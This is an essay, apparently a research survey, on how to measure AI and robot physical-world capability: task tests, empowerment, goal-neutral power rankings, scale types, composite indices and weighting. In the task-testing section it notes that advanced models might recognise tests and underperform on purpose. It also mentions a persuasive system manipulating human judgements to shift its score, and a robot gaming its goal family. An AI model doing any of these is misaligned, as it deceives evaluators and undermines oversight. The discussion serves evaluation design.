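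Readiness is a higher standard than capability, so a risk assessor shouldn't conclude from a low readiness score that a robot is harmless. A robot that breaks things, needs an engineer nearby and has no safety record isn't ready for a hospital, but these problems wouldn't matter much to someone who wanted to use it for sabotage. The record of interventions is useful to both buyers and risk assessors, because it shows how much of its success the robot achieved without human help.

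### What a tester can and can't stage

Task tests mostly match common sense about the ball and the watch. A tester can check whether a robot lifts the ball, or give an arm a tray of watch parts and check a day later whether the watch is keeping time. If assembly takes 100 steps and the arm gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 37% of its watches will work. The test therefore measures reliable precision, which a count of joules misses. But a robot that always lifts the ball and a robot that always assembles the watch both score 100% on their own tasks. To rank the watch higher, the tester has to judge that assembling it is harder or more important. The OECD's levels rely on this kind of judgment.

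Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that realistic tests are expensive and that testers can't ethically stage many unsafe situations. A tester could ask a robot to strike a match over a concrete floor, but passing would show only a little dexterity. The tester would have to rely on what we know about fire to conclude that the same action in dry grass could destroy a forest. That kind of inference works for matches but is much less reliable for a new pathogen or an unfamiliar chemical process, where the tester can observe the first step but nobody knows what would follow. Simulation helps only as far as somebody already understands the physics or biology well enough to program it.

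No test can include taking a star apart, so no system gets a score for it. Success rates also can't go below 0% or above 100%. Both leading language models score 0% for manipulation in Robots' Last Exam. When the best systems approach 100% on a test, testers write harder tasks, and 50% on the new test isn't equivalent to 50% on the old one. Composite indices such as Playground's are meant to link successive tests.

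The task list also limits coverage. RoboDojo's simulated tasks involve 24 skills, including grasping, folding, inserting and using tools, but every task is for a pair of robot arms. A system that could grow dangerous bacteria with automated laboratory equipment would get no credit for that ability. Testers can add a biology task, but they have to think of the ability first.

Task tests are goal-independent in principle, because the tester's instruction replaces the system's own goal. In practice, the system also has to cooperate. A model that refuses to carry a knife will fail a knife-carrying test even if its robot could do it easily. Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to recognise simulated environments as tests, and a model that does so could do badly on purpose. A success is still good evidence of ability, but a failure may mean that the system couldn't do the task or that it didn't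 try. Training a system directly on the task, as RoboDojo does with its demonstrations, probably makes failures easier to interpret, because the system learns to copy successful attempts instead of deciding whether to follow an instruction.

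## Whether a measure can ignore goals and still match common sense

A tester who ranks assembling a watch above lifting a ball is judging which results matter. Empowerment avoids that judgement by treating all distinguishable results alike, so it can rank control of a lamp with a dimmer above control of a dam's floodgates. The dispute is whether any measure can ignore goals and still match common sense, by which moving a city is an enormous change and rearranging the dust in its streets is almost none.

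Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the only way to rank sets of options that satisfies three plausible axioms is by the number of options in each set. The first axiom is that any two sets with a single option rank equally, because neither offers a choice. The second is that having two options is better than having only one of them. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which ranks higher.

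Suppose one machine can do A or B, and another can do C or D. A alone ties with C alone, and adding B to both preserves the tie, so "A or B" ties with "C or B". B alone ties with D alone, and adding C to both preserves that tie, so "C or B" ties with "C or D". The two machines therefore tie, whatever A, B, C and D are.

If the aim is to measure capability, the axiom to reject is the one about single options. Someone who can only flood a town may have no more freedom than someone who can only light a lamp, but can do far more. A measure could instead weight outcomes by mass or energy, without involving anyone's goals, but it would then rank the watch below the ball and give almost no weight to a vial of pathogen.

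Researchers who design penalties for AI side effects have had the same argument. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather everywhere a year later with someone who deliberately sends a hurricane towards an important city. He wondered what separates the two cases except that people care about one of them. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, replied that an impact measure probably can't be useful if it ignores human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah.

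Part of the difference is control, since a butterfly can't choose the weather it causes. But control doesn't explain all of it. A machine that can steer a hurricane into either of two cities has as much control as one that can steer it into either of two empty patches of ocean, but only the first is alarming.

### Whose goals a measure has to ignore

A measure can ignore just the goals of the system it assesses, as replacement price does, or it can ignore everyone's goals, as energy does. The price of assembling a watch stays the same whatever the robot wants, but it would fall if people stopped wanting watches. An amount of energy doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

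DragonGod's criterion refers only to the motivations of the system being assessed, so a measure can still depend on other people's goals. He thought money satisfied all four of his criteria as a measure of influence through human infrastructure. Money would fail this one if it required ignoring everyone's goals, because prices depend heavily on what buyers want. His first criterion, agreement with common sense, also relies on human judgement about what matters.

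The reasons for ignoring a system's goals, such as how easily someone can replace them, don't apply to the widespread opinion that flooding a town is worse than dimming a lamp.

A measure that ignored everyone's goals would give the same score to assessors from different countries or centuries, and it might reveal an ability whose importance nobody had noticed. These are good reasons to want such a measure, but answering the original question doesn't require one.

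An assessor who uses human judgements has to keep them from depending on the system's goals. People may judge arson more harshly than a lightning strike that burns the same forest, so the assessor should ask how bad the burnt forest is without saying how the fire started. The assessor should also collect the answers before the assessment and keep them unchanged. Otherwise a persuasive system could raise or lower its score by changing what people care about.

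### Influence over things no goal concerns

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026), Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig worked out how a measure that ignores goals relates to one that uses them. They ask how much power a robot leaves a person it is helping, when that person has one of several possible goals. Their argument applies equally to a machine's own power.

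They connect empowerment and individual power through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer learns about the person's goal by watching what happens. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed 2 bits.

Individual power sets a minimum for goal revelation. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can guess the goal by seeing which one came about, and will usually be right. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts the success rate into bits. With two possible goals, each attained 90% of the time, events must reveal at least 0.53 bits. (This requires that no course of events satisfies two goals at once.)

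Empowerment sets a maximum. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carry into the world. Empowerment is calculated from the best possible mix of actions, so it is at least as large as whatever the person's actual actions carry. The result is a chain:

minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the actual actions ≤ empowerment.

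High individual power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which a person has three moves and wants to enter one of four rooms. A robot can either unlock the rooms or lock them and switch on a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal.

With the board on, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each move, which allows 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three moves, or stay outside. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. The board scores higher on empowerment although it leaves every goal out of reach, and adding switches or moves widens the gap without limit. The board still scores higher if we count only final states, with 6 bits to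 the rooms' 2.3.

The researchers explain that people care about whether a room is clean, not about "the position of each dust particle". A machine that controls a lot of dust will still score very high on empowerment.

A defender of empowerment could reply that the example assumes its conclusion, because the researchers decided that no goal concerned the switches. This objection is partly right. If we make every reachable state a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, individual power also scores the board higher, again by 6 bits to 2.3. So individual power gives the sensible answer here only because someone chose which outcomes count.

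Goal revelation has a different fault. It can be high for a machine that never attains its goal. Suppose a machine has two possible goals, attains whichever it pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Events then reveal 0.9 bits about the goal. Now swap the results, so that pursuing either goal produces the result of the other. Events still reveal 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal, but the machine never attains it. Its individual power drops sharply, and the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

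Scoring an AI system by how reliably its instructions can be inferred from its results has the same fault. A system that always makes the next chemical on the list instead of the one requested would get full marks. For a risk assessor, that score may not be entirely wrong, since a user who noticed the pattern could get any chemical by asking for the one before it. The system's attainment score would be zero, which would badly understate what that user could do with it.

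The researchers also compared the measures in simulations without useless switches or crossed wires. They created 1,000 environments, each with 50 situations. In each situation, a person had eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, any of which could be the goal. The chance of each action leading to each outcome was set at random. The person always took the action most likely to produce the desired outcome. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average goal revelation was 0.497 bits, of which individual power guaranteed 0.274.

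The chain held in all 50,000 situations, but the situation that ranked highest often differed between measures. The top situation was the same for empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and individual power in 41.8%. The researchers compare this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, because two random picks out of 50 would match only 2% of the time. The differences were also usually small. On average, the situation with the highest individual power ranked above about 96% of the others for goal revelation.

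Empowerment and goal attainment agreed less as the researchers added actions and outcomes, and real machines have far more of both. Every outcome in the simulations was also a possible goal, but in a workshop many outcomes, such as where dust settles, are rarely anyone's goal. The agreement would therefore probably be weaker in a workshop than in the simulations.

### Two machines that no neutral ranking can order

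Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that a definition of power that ignores goals can track how useful a position is for most goals, but only for some comparisons. He needed such a definition because he wanted to know whether AI agents would seek power whatever their final goals.

Tarsney describes a position by all the sets of probabilities that an agent there could give to the possible outcomes, and he offers four ways to compare positions:

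- **Inclusion.** One position gives more power than another if the agent could produce every set of probabilities available in the other, and some more besides.
- **Interiority.** The agent could also go a little beyond anything available in the other position, in every direction. Extra money or energy might do this by making success at any goal slightly more likely.
- **Permuted inclusion.** This is inclusion after swapping the labels of the outcomes, so that it doesn't matter which outcomes the agent can affect.
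- **Permuted interiority.** This is interiority after the same kind of swap.

Inclusion can't rank the lamp switch and the floodgate switch, because neither can do what the other does. Permuted inclusion calls them equal.

Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is certain to choose more power in the sense of interiority, and more likely than not to do so in the sense of inclusion or permuted interiority. For permuted inclusion, he could show only that the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less.

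All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proved that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair can reliably identify which position an agent with random goals is more likely to prefer. We can adapt his proof to a wildfire that will burn exactly one of three valleys. One machine, the shield, can protect any one valley completely, leaving each of the other two with a 50% chance of burning. Another machine, the lure, can raise any one valley's chance of burning to 60%, leaving each of the other two with a 20% chance.

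| Goal | Chance of success with the shield | Chance of success with the lure |
|---|---|---|
| Save one particular valley | 100% | 80% |
| Burn one particular valley | 50% | 60% |

The shield is better for a firefighter and the lure is better for an arsonist. More generally, suppose an agent values its favourite outcome at 1, its least favourite at 0 and the remaining one at x. The shield is then worth (1 + x)/2 on average and the lure (3 + x)/5, so the shield is better whenever x is above one third.

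If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the shield is better for two-thirds of goals. If most goals are like the arsonist's, with one outcome far better than the other two, the lure is better for most of them. Both assumptions treat the three valleys alike, so we can't choose between them by requiring neutrality between outcomes.

An assessor can still calculate a score despite the proof. Tarsney considers averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. On this measure the shield scores 0.69 and the lure 0.65. But these scores don't show which machine is better for most goals, which is much of what a capability score is for.

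Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could attain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A machine that could send the fire into any valley with certainty would be at least as good as the shield and the lure for every goal. If it succeeded 95% of the time, with the remaining 5% split evenly, it would still be better than the lure for every goal, and would be worse than the shield only when x was above about 0.95. So a neutral ranking works best for extremely powerful systems.

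Even this exception depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we divide them finely enough. A machine that fully controls which valley burns still can't choose where each flake of ash lands, so its power is nearly absolute only if we have decided that the ash doesn't matter.

### What the possible replies cost

One reply is to accept a partial ranking, in which one system counts as more capable than another only if it can do everything the other can, at least as reliably, and something more. This ranking ignores everyone's goals and never puts the lamp above the dam. Adding a new kind of action to the comparison also can't reverse the order of two systems, though it can leave them unranked.

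With a partial ranking, though, the assessor often can't say which of two systems is more capable. Tarsney expects inclusion or interiority to rank real choices rarely, if ever, because nearly every choice involves a trade-off. Four specialised machines, each able to do only one of the test cases, would all be unranked, so the measure couldn't place the star-dismantler above the ball-lifter. It therefore fails the common-sense criterion and does poorly on scale too. Robot policies that each win on some tasks, such as the two that grabbed dumbbells and lifted trophies with very different success, would also be unranked. A partial ranking is most useful for comparing successive versions of one system, provided the new version hasn't become worse at anything.

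Another reply is to choose weights for the outcomes and publish them. This ranks every pair and passes the goal-swap test, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores with different ones. But the result matches common sense only if the weights do, and an outcome that isn't on the list gets no weight, which is a problem for generality. The assessor also has to set weights for stars and dust motes in advance.

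Even if the weights are published, whoever chooses them can still do so in their own interest. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of possible goals could produce "convenient" goal sets and wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising goal attainment could game the choice of its own goal family. An assessor should therefore not let the system, or anyone who profits from its score, influence the choice of weights.

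The remaining reply is to take the weights from what people care about. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that an impact measure could include human preferences either as weights on the options an agent can reach or in how the measure describes the world. Pattanaik and Xu (1998) had already done something similar in the study of freedom. *On Preference and Freedom* ranked sets of options using the preferences a reasonable person might have.

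Describing the world in terms that people care about removes much of the difficulty with the watch. Earlier, the goals based on size needed weights of around 10¹⁵⁷ because the watch's parts can be arranged in so many orders. Almost nobody cares which wrong order the parts are in, so all the wrong orders count as one outcome, a watch that doesn't work, and ordinary weights are enough.

Suppose people give a lifted ball a weight of 1, a working watch 100 and a burnt forest a million, and that each machine can also leave things alone, which has a weight of 1. If we multiply each term in the formula for individual power by its weight, machines that reliably lift the ball, make the watch and burn the forest score 1, 6.7 and 19.9 bits respectively. A watchmaking arm that succeeds only half the time scores 4.7. Reliability still raises the score, but the order of the machines comes almost entirely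 from the weights, so the score can't be more trustworthy than the survey that produced them.

Human weights also make the score depend on more than physics. Krakovna mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is special in some way. The robot makes the same movement in both cases, so an assessor can't tell how much the spill matters without knowing something about what people want.

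She acknowledged that if an impact measure needs human preferences, building one may be no easier than teaching an AI system human values in general. This matters less for measurement, because a penalty has to guide an AI system through every situation it meets, while an assessor can use rough weights. Ranking the fire above the ball doesn't require knowing exactly how bad the fire is.

Some assessors might prefer to keep a neutral count of options and use human preferences only as a supplement, as the economist Amartya Sen suggested for freedom. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that a combined ranking is fully consistent only if the preferences already agree with the freedom ranking. For example, if we call two machines equal whenever the count and human preferences disagree, the floodgates equal both a dimmer with 1,024 settings and a dimmer with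 512. But the larger dimmer ranks above the smaller one, assuming people slightly prefer more settings, so the ranking is inconsistent. A weighted sum avoids this by specifying how much extra importance makes up for having fewer options.

The most serious problem with human weights is that they make a measure less general. People can say how bad a flood is, but they have no opinion about an unfamiliar compound whose effects nobody knows, and few could say how much worse it would be to take apart ten stars than one. An assessor could give unfamiliar outcomes a high weight until someone has studied them. This would produce some false alarms, but an ability that nobody had thought about would no longer score zero.

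## Whether one number can cover every scale and kind of action

Even if assessors agree that flooding a town matters more than dimming a lamp, they still have to put actions as different as causing a flood, making a watch and dismantling a star on one scale. They also have to know what it means for one system to score twice as high as another.

### What a score allows an assessor to say

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) draws on a theory in which measuring means assigning numbers so that relations between the numbers match relations between the things measured. For example, if one system is at least as capable as another, its number should be at least as large. What the numbers mean beyond their order depends on the type of scale, and most researchers still use types that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens described in 1946.

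On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything, as with finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same change as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so two metres is twice as long as one metre.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a way to check for a ratio scale. If we measure the same thing with two different reference standards, the results should be proportional, as temperatures in kelvins and degrees Rankine are. Celsius and Fahrenheit fail this check because converting between them also requires adding a constant.

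Empowerment can fail this check, because a finer resolution can add the same number of bits to every score. Positions that scored 5 and 10 bits might then score 6 and 11, so the second would no longer be twice the first. Individual power has the same problem, because listing every goal twice adds one bit to every score.

| Measure | Type of scale | What a doubled score means |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in joules | Ratio | Twice the energy |
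| Price, from a fixed list | Ratio | Twice the cost of getting the result elsewhere |
| Kardashev rating | Interval | Nothing, but adding 0.1 means ten times the power |
| Optimisation power | Ratio, for a fixed baseline | As unlikely as getting the original result twice independently |
| Empowerment | Ratio for a fixed list of results, otherwise interval at best | With a fixed list and no noise, the square of the number of reachable results |
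| Individual power | Interval, for a fixed goal family | Nothing, but adding 1 bit means twice as many equally reliable goals |
| Success rate | Ratio for the tasks, ordinal for ability | Twice as many successes on those tasks |
| OECD levels | Ordinal | Nothing |

None of these measures can show that one system is "twice as capable" as another without a further assumption. A machine that delivers twice as much energy is twice as capable only if capability is the same thing as energy. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, makes this point about tests. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Similarly, a robot that doubles its success rate on RoboDojo's tasks hasn't necessarily become twice as dexterous.

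Researchers can aim for a ratio scale and still collect ordinal data. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents scales of task difficulty intended to have an absolute zero and meaningful ratios. But its rubrics only sort tasks into levels from 0 to 5, which the paper acknowledges are ordinal.

### Forty powers of ten

The test cases range from about 0.02 joules for the watch to more than 10⁴¹ joules for the star. Over a range this wide, a step on the scale should represent the same change at both ends. Logarithms are the only smooth scales on which multiplying the energy by ten always adds the same amount to the score. Equal steps aren't equally difficult, but that doesn't make the unit a bad one. The degree is a good unit of temperature even though cooling an object by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

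Like the logarithm of mass, the logarithm of energy makes large differences look small. If an assessor scales it so that the watch scores 0 and the star scores 100, burning 2,000 hectares of forest instead of 1,000 adds only 0.7 points. A margin of error of one point either way covers a sevenfold range of energy, though it sounds very precise.

Doing arithmetic with the compressed scores is worse. If a machine has an even chance of burning the thousand hectares and otherwise only lifts the ball, averaging the two logarithms gives a score equivalent to about 19 million joules, roughly enough to boil 56 litres of water. The true average is nearly ten million times higher. An assessor should therefore average the joules first and then take the logarithm.

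The choice of axis can also change how fast progress appears. The essay on y-axes gives METR's time horizons as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis that starts at one second, reaching Opus 4.5 took 14 doublings, and Opus 4.6 added only 1.3. We can't determine from the data which axis shows the true rate of progress, but both rank the models in the same order.

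For physical acts, the purpose of the measure can determine whether to use a linear or logarithmic scale. A fire service should count hectares, because twice the area needs roughly twice the crews. A logarithmic scale is more useful for showing a fire and a star on the same chart.

A scale for all systems must also have no ceiling, and its steps must not change when a stronger system arrives. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks AI models by a composite capability score in which the worst model on each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. If we scored lifting robots this way, a robot that lifts 60 kg would score 1 if it were the strongest in a group whose weakest member lifts 20 kg. If a robot that lifts 100 kg then joined the group, the first robot's score would fall to 0.5, even though it could still lift 60 kg. This scoring is acceptable for ranking a fixed group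 but not for tracking progress over decades.

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to link easy and hard tests statistically, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. Its model assumes that a system's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the system's capability and the test's difficulty. On this curve, a system two units above the test's difficulty scores 88%, and a system one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two systems even if they never took the same test.

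The size of the intervals depends on the assumed curve. On a straight line, the first system would be 38 percentage points above the middle and the second 23 points below, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2. According to the essay on y-axes, a straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark data about as well as the curve, so the data don't show which intervals are right. Linking also requires some systems to score between 0% and 100% on both tests, which is impossible for physical feats that no existing system can begin. A linked scale can therefore be extended as systems improve, but it can't be extended to stars in advance.

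### Ten axes in one index

Each family of measures leaves something out, so it is natural to measure several things and combine them. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does this with ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, embodiment, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput. On each axis, a baseline such as a well-tuned language model scores 0 and a target such as a team of experts scores 1. The index is a weighted geometric mean:

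index = (the product of x^w over all axes)^(1/W),

where x is the score on an axis, w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and every other axis 1.

An index like this has several advantages. Improving on any axis never lowers it, anyone can see which axis is holding a system back, and the weights are public. A geometric mean also keeps the ranking the same whatever units we use. Suppose one machine moves 10 kg and scores 2 for precision, while another moves 4 kg and scores 6. The ordinary average puts the first machine ahead if we use kilograms and the second ahead if we use tonnes. The geometric mean puts the second ahead in either unit, because changing the unit multiplies both machines' geometric means by the same factor.

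That protection holds only if every axis has a true zero, and Chojecki's baselines move the zero. If two robots succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the first robot's score is 1.2 times the second's. Measured from a baseline of 40%, it is twice the second's, which could change the overall ranking.

Embodiment is the important axis for physical-world capability. Chojecki scores it by multiplying a robot's real-world success rate, a safety score, and a term for how closely simulated results match real ones, then taking the cube root. The formula has no term for the size of the effect, and any critical incident, such as a severe injury or an uncontrolled hazard, reduces the safety score to zero. A robot that set a forest on fire would therefore score zero for embodiment, and its whole index would also be zero because the index multiplies the axes. The safety score also depends on what a robot is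 inclined to do, so it would fail the goal-swap test.

Each axis also has a ceiling, because any system that matches or exceeds the expert target scores 1. A machine that could dismantle stars might therefore score no higher than a good engineering team. Chojecki suggests reporting the index as odds, which spreads out scores near the top but can't distinguish between systems that all score exactly 1.

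### Changing the weights

Suppose a factory robot scores 0.8 on embodiment and 0.6 on the other nine axes, while a research agent with a clumsy robot arm scores 0.2 on embodiment and 0.66 on the rest.

| Weight on embodiment | Factory robot | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 1 (same as most axes) | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses at a weight of about 0.65. Nothing about either system determines whether embodiment should count as much as planning or half as much.

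If we disconnect the research agent's arm, its embodiment score and its index both fall to zero, however good it is at everything else. Chojecki avoids this by giving embodiment a weight of zero for software agents, which raises the index to 0.66. But if we then attach a very poor arm that scores 0.01, and the default weights apply again, the index falls to 0.54. The agent can do everything it could do before and a little more, so an index of capability should not fall.

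Another option is to replace zeros with a tiny positive number, called a floor, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averaged GPT-5's scores in ten cognitive domains, including one score of zero. The ordinary average was 58%, and the geometric mean was 16% with a floor of one in a million. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently AI models use text, uses a floor of one in a billion, which would lower GPT-5's geometric mean to 8%. A floor of 1% would raise it to 39%.

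Penalising gaps makes sense for Fourati, who wants a measure of general intelligence, but it underrates dangerous specialists, as a worst-case score does. A specialist that scores 1 on one axis and 0.1 on nine others has an ordinary average of 0.19 and a geometric mean of 0.13. If we raise each score to the tenth power, average the results and take the tenth root, the specialist gets 0.79. This kind of average gives high scores more weight, but the assessor still has to decide which scores on different axes are equally alarming.

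### How much weights matter in practice

Recent tests of AI models give mixed evidence on whether the choice of weights changes a ranking. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, the ranking was the same under all four weightings tested. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on running an online shop, compared three weightings, and only closely matched models in the middle of the ranking changed places. But in *Dual Exam* (2026), weighting each domain equally instead of each question moved one model from sixth to second, though the leader stayed the same.

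Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tried 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks in a public leaderboard of 4,576 language models. The top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models took first place at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of trials.

Weights matter less when the components agree. Sha and Zhao proved that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no combination with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so a combination can reach 0.99 with each. Among 188 mostly well-known models, a maths test and a reasoning test had a correlation of −0.64, which limits any combination to 0.42. (In the full set of models, the correlation between these two tests was positive.)

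Physical capability looks more like the second case. Goals based on arrangement and goals based on size rank the hypothetical machines for the watch, the ball and the fire in exactly opposite orders, a correlation of −1. No combined ranking can agree with both, so the result depends on the weights. Real machines may be less extreme, but a stable leaderboard for language models is weak evidence that an index of physical capability would be stable.

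### Combining rankings without weights

An assessor might try to avoid weights by treating each measure's ranking of the systems as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using old results for three language models on a logic test.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
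| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two criteria out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote across the criteria produces no winner. Adding up each model's ranks avoids such cycles, but then including another model can reverse the order of two models whose results haven't changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

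The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method can avoid all such problems. With at least three candidates and at least two criteria, no method that works for every possible set of rankings can meet three conditions and always produce a consistent order. The first condition is that if every criterion ranks one candidate above another, the result must do the same. The second is that the order of two candidates must depend only on how the criteria rank those two. The third is that no single criterion may always decide the result. Moritz Hardt and a co-author adapted the theorem to AI benchmarks in 2024, and *Metritocracy* (2025) cites their finding that benchmarks with more diverse tasks tend to give less stable rankings.

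The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, and real rankings are often more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent order every time with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Measures of energy, precision and speed are probably closer to the second case.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that only the rankings are available. If the assessor can say how much extra precision makes up for a given loss of energy, a weighted sum always gives a consistent order. Interval scales alone don't determine this trade-off between the axes, so the assessor still has to choose the weights.

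### A profile, and the need for a threshold

These difficulties are a good reason not to use a single number. A profile can instead report physical capabilities separately: how much energy a system can direct or release, how finely it can place things, how many results it can choose between, and how reliably it succeeds. This doesn't require deciding how much precision is equivalent to a given amount of energy.

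*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that a sensible weight for an axis depends on the range the axis covers, not only on how important the axis is. If the embodiment axis runs from dropping a cup to holding it, it should get much less weight than if it runs from dropping a cup to building a factory. Putting every axis on a scale from 0 to 1 hides this difference, and giving the axes equal weights doesn't correct for it.

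Averages can also hide what a user most needs to know. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom when researchers pooled all the positive measures, but it had the best result for supporting creativity. A laboratory that handles pathogens needs to know whether an AI system can grow bacteria with the laboratory's equipment, and the system's average over folding shirts and plugging in chargers wouldn't show that. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing examples of what systems produce.

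In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) try to keep a single number by calculating the weight of each test instead of choosing it. The weight depends on how complex the test is and how much it differs from the others, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. This is a sensible correction for redundancy, but a simple task can have serious consequences. Striking a match is very simple, so a physical version of this index would give little weight to starting a forest fire.

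Rule-makers object that a profile alone doesn't settle a decision. An official, for example, must decide whether or not a system needs a licence. Any rule that turns a profile into a decision combines the axes somehow, and with a published index people can at least see how. Researchers also need a single number when they compare thousands of cases. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audits whether academic studies fairly represent what AI can do, used Epoch's index to compare the models those studies tested. It acknowledges that a single index hides the differences within a profile and can underrate specialists, but only 11 of the 12,668 cases in its main analysis involved models specialised in coding, so this probably had little effect on the results.

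A decision does have to be made, but it doesn't require a scale on which "twice as capable" means something. A pass mark on an exam only needs scores that put candidates in the right order. The decision doesn't require one combined score either, since a regulator can set a separate limit for each capability. Chojecki assigns levels this way, using minimum scores on individual axes and some further tests instead of the index. A system has to meet all of his minimums to reach a level, and embodiment is optional even for the level he calls full AGI. For dangerous capabilities, though, exceeding any one limit should trigger a closer look, which would catch the specialist whose ordinary average was only 0.19.

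Separate limits have drawbacks. Somebody must choose each limit, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing weights, and more limits mean more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests wrongly flags a harmless system 2% of the time, about 18% of harmless systems will exceed at least one limit. A regulator who can inspect only three systems out of twenty must also still rank them. A composite index is a reasonable way to do that, provided that the regulator first inspects any system that exceeds a separate limit.

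## Whether to measure the model, its body or its access

A regulator who sets a limit on a capability also has to say what counts as the system. An AI model on a server with no equipment can't move anything directly, so it scores zero for physical-world capability. The same model might assemble watches with a precise robot arm, make new compounds in an automated laboratory, or build a bridge if enough people followed its instructions.

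### Where the system ends

An assessor could score the model alone. Developers train and release models, so this score would show what a release adds, and it wouldn't go out of date when somebody bought a better robot arm. But a model without equipment has no physical effects to measure.

Scoring the model with its present equipment avoids that problem, because a tester can watch the complete system act. Someone deciding whether to let a particular robot into a hospital needs this score. But it can quickly become obsolete, since anyone with access to the model can connect it to different equipment.

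The most inclusive option is to score the model with whatever it could obtain, because a system that was really trying would look for better tools. A score based on present equipment misses the difference between a model that could build itself a workshop and one that couldn't. However, there is no obvious limit to what a model could obtain.

Even the equipment a system has now is hard to list. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list energy, data, software, computing power, networks and time among the things an AI system may depend on, and say that evaluators often neglect some of them. People and other machines may also do part of a system's thinking, which can make it hard to tell where the system starts and ends. A robot can extend its reach by using nearby objects as tools.

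### Hanson's objection about wealth

When Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation in bits, Robin Hanson commented that it wasn't clear how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who wants a house on a remote island will probably get one, and so scores highly on Yudkowsky's measure, even if they couldn't build any of it themselves.

Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone uses the work of the engineers who designed it. This is often true, but John Wentworth describes an exception in *Three Notions of “Power”*. In 1774 Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. The king could have paid almost any price,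 but hardly anyone knew what worked, and buyers couldn't tell a real treatment from the many fakes.

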